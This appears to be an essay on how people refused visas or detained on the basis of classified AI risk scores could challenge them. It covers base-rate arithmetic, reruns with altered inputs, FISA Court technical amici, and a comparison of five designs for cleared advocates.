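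The trial does not show how often judges corrected a wrong recommendation. Some of the 70% must be cases where the judge would have made the same decision anyway. In a separate comparison, the assessment's recommendations produced more false alarms about reoffending than judges working alone, so following them more closely might have made the judges harsher.

Judges also override the scores for good and bad reasons. In one study of 62 judges, a minority did better than the algorithm, apparently because they made good use of details it did not have. The weaker judges were more likely to jail defendants with an out-of-state address, even though such an address predicted little. In Virginia, when judges departed from a sentencing tool's advice, black defendants tended to get longer sentences. A visa official might similarly give too much weight to a border town, even if the software did not.

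Laboratory studies also found that algorithmic advice had modest effects. In one, people changed their prediction in only 7% of cases after seeing the advice. In another, people with the advice did better than people without it, but worse than the algorithm alone.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the evidence does not suggest judges rely too heavily on these tools. That is more reassuring than the 1999 experiment in which a faulty automated aid misled many of its users. But a judge at a bail hearing can usually hear from the defendant and a lawyer, and can learn what went into the score. A visa official may have only a paper file and a classified rating with no breakdown. The findings about judges are therefore weak evidence that the official would notice a mistake.

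It is unclear whether an explanation beside the score would help, since the review finds large gaps in research on how judges respond to AI advice. An explanation that left out the real cause could make a bad score more convincing, but an accurate one that listed three visits to a border town would at least give the official something to ask the traveller about.

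## How a cleared advocate for AI decisions could be set up

The official who signed the traveller's refusal could have asked about the three trips, but an advocate who joins the case later starts with a letter that mentions only security grounds. The advocate can't argue that the score was wrong until someone discloses that there was one. The agency or its contractor holds nearly everything else the advocate would need.

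### Notice and the input data

The advocate first needs to be told that an AI output contributed to the decision being challenged. Public registers of government AI do not provide this notice. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026) cites a study that describes Canada's federal AI register as offering "visibility without contestability". A register might show that the immigration service uses a scoring tool, but not that the tool scored a particular traveller.

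To avoid warning smugglers, the agency could notify the advocate's office, not the traveller, whenever a classified score contributed to a refusal. In its letter to the traveller, the agency would mention only that an independent office can examine refusals made on security grounds. Notifying the office would also help people who would never have thought of suing.

The advocate then needs the data that the system used. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) defines contestability as giving people information they can use to demand that someone revoke a decision. It argues that the cause of a wrong decision sometimes lies outside the model's internal logic. If the agency attached a stranger's journeys to the traveller's name, a list of the traveller's real bookings would help challenge the decision more than a statistical test would.

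The traveller already knows much of this information, having made the journeys. The advocate could ask them for a full travel history before reading the closed file, while the two can still talk freely, and then compare it with what the system received.

### Running the system again

Agencies and contractors update their software. Suppose the system scored the traveller in March and the contractor updated it in June. If the advocate corrected the travel data in September and the new score was "medium", nobody could tell whether the correction or the update had changed the score. The agency therefore has to keep the version that produced the original score, its settings (including the cut-off for "high risk") and the logs of what happened to the file.

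Caputo would require agencies to keep a "Model and System Dossier" for every AI system they use in an administrative action, covering the system's purpose, evaluation, monitoring and versions. An update that effectively changed the rule the system applies would require a new public process. Caputo's proposal is for ordinary agencies, but a classified dossier could give a cleared advocate the same records.

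An advocate who has the right version of the system can run it on altered inputs. The closest recent proposal is *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026), which would give people a right of "counterfactual interrogation". After an adverse decision, a person would have 30 days to request access to a test version and could submit up to 50 changed inputs. Stewart's invented example is Maria, a 58-year-old job applicant who scores 0.42 when the pass mark is 0.60. When she changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, her score rises to 0.71. This gives her grounds for an appeal, and the employer has to justify the difference.

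For fraud detection and national security, Stewart would let only licensed representatives run the tests. Such a representative is close to a cleared advocate, and the restriction answers part of the objection about leaks. People who could query the system freely might learn its limits and teach others to stay just inside them, but a lawyer who runs 50 logged queries in a secure room is a much smaller risk.

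Stewart also gives some evidence that access matters. In a collection of 168 legal disputes over algorithms, challengers won 101 of the 109 resolved cases in which they obtained evidence about the system, but only one of the 11 in which they did not. Four people received detailed explanations but no such evidence, and all four lost.

The gap probably exaggerates the effect of access. Stewart attributes it largely to selection, because lawyers take strong cases and judges may grant access to claims they already find convincing. One researcher coded all the cases, and in borderline ones counted challengers as having access if they could make specific, testable claims about the system. The definition of access therefore includes part of what makes a challenge succeed. The four cases in which the system was explained but the challenge failed are suggestive, but there are only four.

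Stewart compares rigging the test version to cheating on car emissions tests. He proposes logs that record any difference in processing, unannounced tests by regulators, and penalties. If an organisation has not kept the evidence, the burden of proof would shift to it. This rule would be especially useful in a closed case, where the advocate has no other source of evidence.

A rerun might show that the trips raised the traveller's score from medium to high, but it could not show whether they deserved that much weight.

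### What a flag is worth

The advocate needs system-level evidence to judge that. Suppose the visa system scores 1,000,000 people in a year, 100 of whom are real threats. It flags 90% of the threats and 0.5% of everyone else.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real threats | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Everyone else | about 5,000 | about 994,900 | 999,900 |
| Total | about 5,090 | about 994,910 | 1,000,000 |

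Of the roughly 5,090 people the system flags, 90 (about 1.8%) are real threats, so it flags about 55 harmless people for each dangerous one it catches. This happens because there are so many harmless travellers that even a small error rate among them produces far more flags than there are threats to find.

The government could truthfully call the same system 99.5% accurate, since it classifies that share of all travellers correctly. But a system that never flagged anyone would be 99.99% accurate.

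The traveller's file contains none of these figures. A better system that wrongly flagged only 0.001% of harmless people would produce about ten false flags and 90 correct ones, so about 90% of the people it flagged would be threats. The traveller's file could be identical under either system, with the same journeys and the same "high risk" rating. Even a careful advocate could not tell from the file whether the rating was right 90% of the time or 1.8%, because that depends on what happened to other people. Loomis had the same difficulty with his COMPAS score.

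The flag is still informative, because it raises the chance that a random traveller is a threat from one in 10,000 to about one in 57. That justifies a closer look but is a poor reason to refuse entry without one. A government might accept turning away about 55 harmless visitors to stop one attacker, but few people would accept the same ratio for detention. An official who sees only the words "high risk" probably does not know they are making this trade-off.

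The average can also hide a high error rate for a particular group. Suppose 10,000 of the million travellers had visited the border town, and two of those visitors were threats. If the system flagged both, along with 1,000 harmless visitors, only about 0.2% of its flags on this group would be right. This is the figure that matters to a traveller from the group, so the advocate should ask for error rates by group as well as overall.

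An agency may not have these figures, but it could estimate the overall share of correct flags from a sample. If investigators thoroughly checked 100 randomly chosen flagged people and found two threats, the advocate could tell the judge, with roughly 95% confidence, that no more than about 7% of flags were right. Investigators would sometimes be unsure whether a person was dangerous, and should record those doubts.

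Sampling is much worse at finding the threats the system missed. Only ten of the 994,910 unflagged people are dangerous, so even a sample of 10,000 would have about a 10% chance of including one. This limits what the advocate can say about the system's value to the public, but it does not weaken the case for a person the system flagged.

### What the official did with the score

The government could reply that the score only started an inquiry and an official made the decision. Human review would help, but perhaps less than it seems. Suppose officials confirm 90% of the real threats among the flagged people and wrongly confirm 10% of the harmless ones. They would refuse 81 threats and about 500 harmless travellers, so about 14% of the refusals would be right. This assumes that the officials' mistakes are unrelated to the system's. If the border town makes both more likely to flag harmless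 people, the share would be lower.

The advocate therefore needs a record of what the human reviewer saw, whether the reviewer saw the score before forming a view, how long the review took and what reasons the reviewer gave at the time. The advocate also needs to know how often reviewers depart from the score. Stewart would require an organisation to justify a large change in the score even if it insisted that a human had reached the conclusion independently. The score's errors matter if it influenced the reviewer, and otherwise the agency should explain why it uses the score.

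Written reasons may not be enough, because software can supply those too. Cen and colleagues report that a lawyer in the litigation over Canada's Chinook tool argued that standard wording about insufficient evidence was replacing language that would have revealed officers' doubts about applicants' honesty. Officers who have such doubts must contact the applicant, but they can refuse for insufficient evidence without doing so. If the lawyer is right, the record would not show a doubt that the applicant could have answered.

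### A lawyer and an engineer on the same secret file

A barrister could ask for everything described so far but would need an expert to use much of it. The FISA Court's technical amici are a working precedent. In October 2018 the court designated Ana Antón of the Georgia Institute of Technology, Ben Johnson of Obsidian Security and Robert Lee of the SANS Institute. By the end of the month it had appointed Johnson to help with the technical aspects of a proposed application and given the government a week to object to his seeing the classified papers. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Notice Concerning the Court's Order of October 29, 2018, Appointing Amicus Curiae* (2018), the government agreed to let him see them, as long as he had the right clearances.

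Johnson and the lawyer David Kris were later amici in No. 19-218. As the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re [Redacted], Non-U.S. Persons* recounts, the FBI wanted to watch foreign targets. Surveillance law requires the government to show that a foreign power or its agent is using, or is about to use, each "facility" it wants to monitor. They argued for a narrow meaning of "facility," but the published opinion omits their definition. Judge Rosemary Collyer preferred the ordinary, broad meaning and approved the surveillance in March 2020.

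The case is a weak precedent for testing an AI output because the dispute was about what a statute meant. The published account does not suggest that Johnson ran a system or checked a result about a particular person.

The law on amici may already cover some uses of AI. According to Chin, the House Judiciary Committee understood the duty to appoint an amicus as covering the application of settled law to novel technologies. However, the committee excluded routine applications that depend on facts, and an individual's risk score would usually appear in those.

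Later orders show how a judge could let the lawyer choose the expert. In its December 2020 *Order Appointing Amicus Curiae*, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court appointed Amy Jeffress and invited her to name a cleared person with relevant expertise if she needed help. She asked for a lawyer, Tianyi Xin, whom the court appointed nine days later. An advocate could ask for a statistician in the same way, an option that British and Canadian rules don't expressly offer.

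The government accepted that both women should see the same papers. But in its reply to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Order Appointing Additional Amicus Curiae* (2020), it warned that in future cases it might insist on removing parts that an amicus did not need to know. This could seriously restrict an engineer, because an agency might provide the code but withhold the intelligence data when the fault was in how the system combined them. The judge should hear from the expert before deciding what the expert needs to see.

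Cleared experts are also scarce. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Individuals Designated as Eligible to Serve as an Amicus Curiae* lists ten people, four of them technologists. The technologists' employers work mainly in cybersecurity and digital forensics, but the visa system would require someone who knows statistics and machine learning. Courts, tribunals and oversight bodies could share a larger pool, with some members from government laboratories like the one that tested facial recognition for British police. Laboratory staff would have clearances and equipment, but the excluded party might doubt their independence. AI auditing tools could do some of the repetitive testing, though the expert would still have to confirm their findings.

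### A gist of a score

Finally, the traveller needs a gist. If the trips can safely be disclosed, the gist could name them and give their effect on the score. If not, the advocate could ask the judge to allow a general question about the traveller's journeys.

When a score combines hundreds of small signals, listing them would help nobody, so the gist could instead describe the main kinds of data and how often the rating is right. For example, it could state that about two in every 100 people with this rating turn out to be threats. The traveller's solicitor could use that figure to argue in open court, and no criterion would be revealed. The agency might object that the figure exposes a weakness, but a smuggler who learned that the system produces many false alarms would still not know how to avoid being flagged.

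A figure about the whole system, such as its error rate, cannot replace an allegation that the traveller can answer. If the government believes that the trips were for smuggling, a traveller told only the error rate would not know to explain that they were visits to a dying parent. The government should provide both kinds of gist whenever the score rests on identifiable facts.

### Proposals since 2008

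Lawyers proposed parts of this arrangement before agencies used modern AI. In *Technological Due Process* (2008), Danielle Keats Citron argued that automated government decision systems should keep audit trails and that hearing officers should explain how far they had relied on a computer's output. She also recognized that having an expert examine a program could look too expensive in one person's case and still be worthwhile, since correcting a fault helps everyone the program affects.

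In *Big Data and Due Process* (2014), Kate Crawford and Jason Schultz argued that people should be notified of important predictions about them and have a chance to challenge those predictions before a neutral arbiter. Both proposals focus on the person's own hearing, so someone else would need to stand in for that person when the evidence is secret.

Ashley Deeks looked for substitutes outside the courtroom. Her *Secrecy Surrogates* argues that technology companies, states and cities, and foreign allies can check secret operations because they have expertise and the government needs their help. In her Just Security essay, she applies the idea to AI. For example, an ally might refuse to share passenger data with a system it distrusted.

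These bodies could restrain a bad programme, but none has a duty to the refused traveller. A company that earns money from the system has a reason to play down its faults. Patel (2025), reviewing Deeks's later book in *Peering into the ‘Double Black Box’ of National Security and AI*, doubts that companies will constrain the agencies they urge to adopt AI.

The book also suggests that the FISA Court would ask about a system's training data, parameters and error rates when the government sought permission to watch someone. Patel doubts the court would ask unprompted and proposes that Congress require these disclosures. She would also have the court examine AI in its Section 702 reviews. Amici could then argue about evidence that the court might never receive at present.

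*Recommendations for Government Development and Use of Advanced Automated Systems* (Landau, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024) treats the ability to challenge a decision effectively as critical to fairness and includes a chapter on procurement. The purchase contract matters to a cleared advocate because an agency cannot grant a rerun if it never bought the right to one. Stewart's licensed representatives come closest to a proposal for the advocate's role.

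### Five possible designs

| Design | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| An advocate for each case | Can find errors in one person's file | Sees error rates only if the court orders disclosure |
| A standing advocate who tests samples | Can measure errors across the system | Does not hear each person's explanation |
| The person's own cleared lawyer | Has the client's trust and knows the client's story | Depends on the government for clearance |
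| An expert appointed by the court | Can answer technical questions neutrally | Argues for nobody |
| No adverse decision without a gist | Gives the person something to answer | Agencies may disguise the role of the score |

There are too many decisions to rely on individual advocates alone. Giving each of the 5,090 flagged travellers 40 hours of an advocate's time would take about 120 full-time lawyers a year. Britain seems to have fewer than 50 special advocates, most of whom do other work as well. Even the FISA Court's 2020 order allowed about 12 weeks from appointment to oral argument. If only one flagged traveller in 20 brought a challenge, six full-time advocates might be enough, but cost, delay and ignorance of their rights would deter many people with good cases. Lyons and colleagues list the same barriers to challenging algorithmic decisions in court.

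A standing advocate could investigate the random sample of 100 flagged people in about 4,000 hours at the same rate of 40 hours each, or a little over two people's work for a year. Finding a fault in the sample would help everyone the system scored, including those who never sued. Caputo makes the same case for audits, because agencies and judges can reuse them across many decisions. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court took a step in this direction with its *Order Appointing an Amicus Curiae* (2020), which concerned the accuracy of the FBI's applications in general after the Carter Page affair.

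Chin proposes a permanent special advocate's office at the FISA Court, which would oppose the government and also audit applications after judges had approved them. For an AI system, the later audits might matter most, since they would show how earlier flags turned out. Chin considers the objections that the office could slow the court and make the government less candid with the judges. Testing by sample largely avoids delay because most of it can happen outside urgent cases. A loss of candour is harder to rule out, although the FISA amici do not seem to have caused one.

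A permanent office might grow too close to the agency it tests or too dependent on it. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) argues that reviewers need irrevocable access to the record, and that a provider should not decide which cases they may hear. The office should therefore have its own budget, its own secure storage and the power to copy test results. The removal of Rachel Toney's files supports each of these measures. The office would also need to be kept staffed. The American privacy board that Deeks suggests as a model for an AI watchdog had only one member in April 2026.

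Review bodies can already examine secret systems without representing anyone. Canada's National Security and Intelligence Review Agency was studying the security services' use of AI when it last updated its page for *Review of the Use and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in National Security* (2025). An advocate could use such a review to decide where to look, but would still have to raise the point before a judge who could change the decision.

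The person's own lawyer would be the natural choice if lawyers could easily get and keep clearances. Mark Zaid, a Washington lawyer who represents whistleblowers, sued after the Trump administration revoked his clearance. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President*, a federal judge granted him a preliminary injunction in December 2025. The judge held that courts could review the government's failure to give him an individual process, but not its predictions about national security. That protects a lawyer from summary revocation, but the government could still revoke the clearance after a proper procedure.

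A private lawyer who had read the closed file would also have to keep its secret contents from the client, as a special advocate does. The private lawyer's advantage would come mostly from talking with the client before reading the file. A solicitor who had spent weeks with the traveller might already know about the traveller's dying parent and recognise the dates in the file.

An expert appointed by the court is the cheapest way to settle a narrow technical dispute, such as whether the trips changed the score. But experts answer the questions judges ask, so if the judge never asked about people who visit the border town, a neutral expert might have no reason to check. The expert would work better alongside an advocate who could propose questions and challenge the answers.

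All four roles could give AI decisions false legitimacy. An agency could mention the advocate in every refusal letter even if the advocate had only two staff and no access to the logs. Stewart acknowledges the wider criticism that formal safeguards can become rituals. As a precaution, the office could publish each year the number of systems it asked to test, the requests that agencies refused, the errors it found and the decisions that changed. Most of these numbers would reveal nothing about an individual case. The office should also be able to resign publicly from a system, as John Cline did from the FISA Court's panel, so that people do not assume it carried out tests it could not perform.

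The last design needs no new institution. If the government could not give the person a gist of an AI output, it could not rely on that output for a decision against them, so the burden of secrecy would fall on the agency. This would extend the *AF* rule on control orders to AI outputs and to people it does not protect, including visa applicants.

Agencies could get around the rule by letting the score guide an official who then wrote down a different reason. The advocate would need the human reviewer's record to catch this. The rule would also allow a clear, answerable gist based on a system that was usually wrong. In some cases it would let in a dangerous person because the only evidence was a score that the agency could not safely describe.

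The rule could therefore be stricter when the consequences are more serious. When the government wants to detain someone, the case for an absolute ban on using unexplained scores is strong, and the gist should include the error rate. For a visitor's visa, a judge might instead give an unexplained score less weight, as the EU's Court of Justice allowed for secret evidence in *Kadi*. A judge can do that sensibly only if someone has measured how often the score is right, so even this milder rule would need a standing advocate or an expert to test the system.
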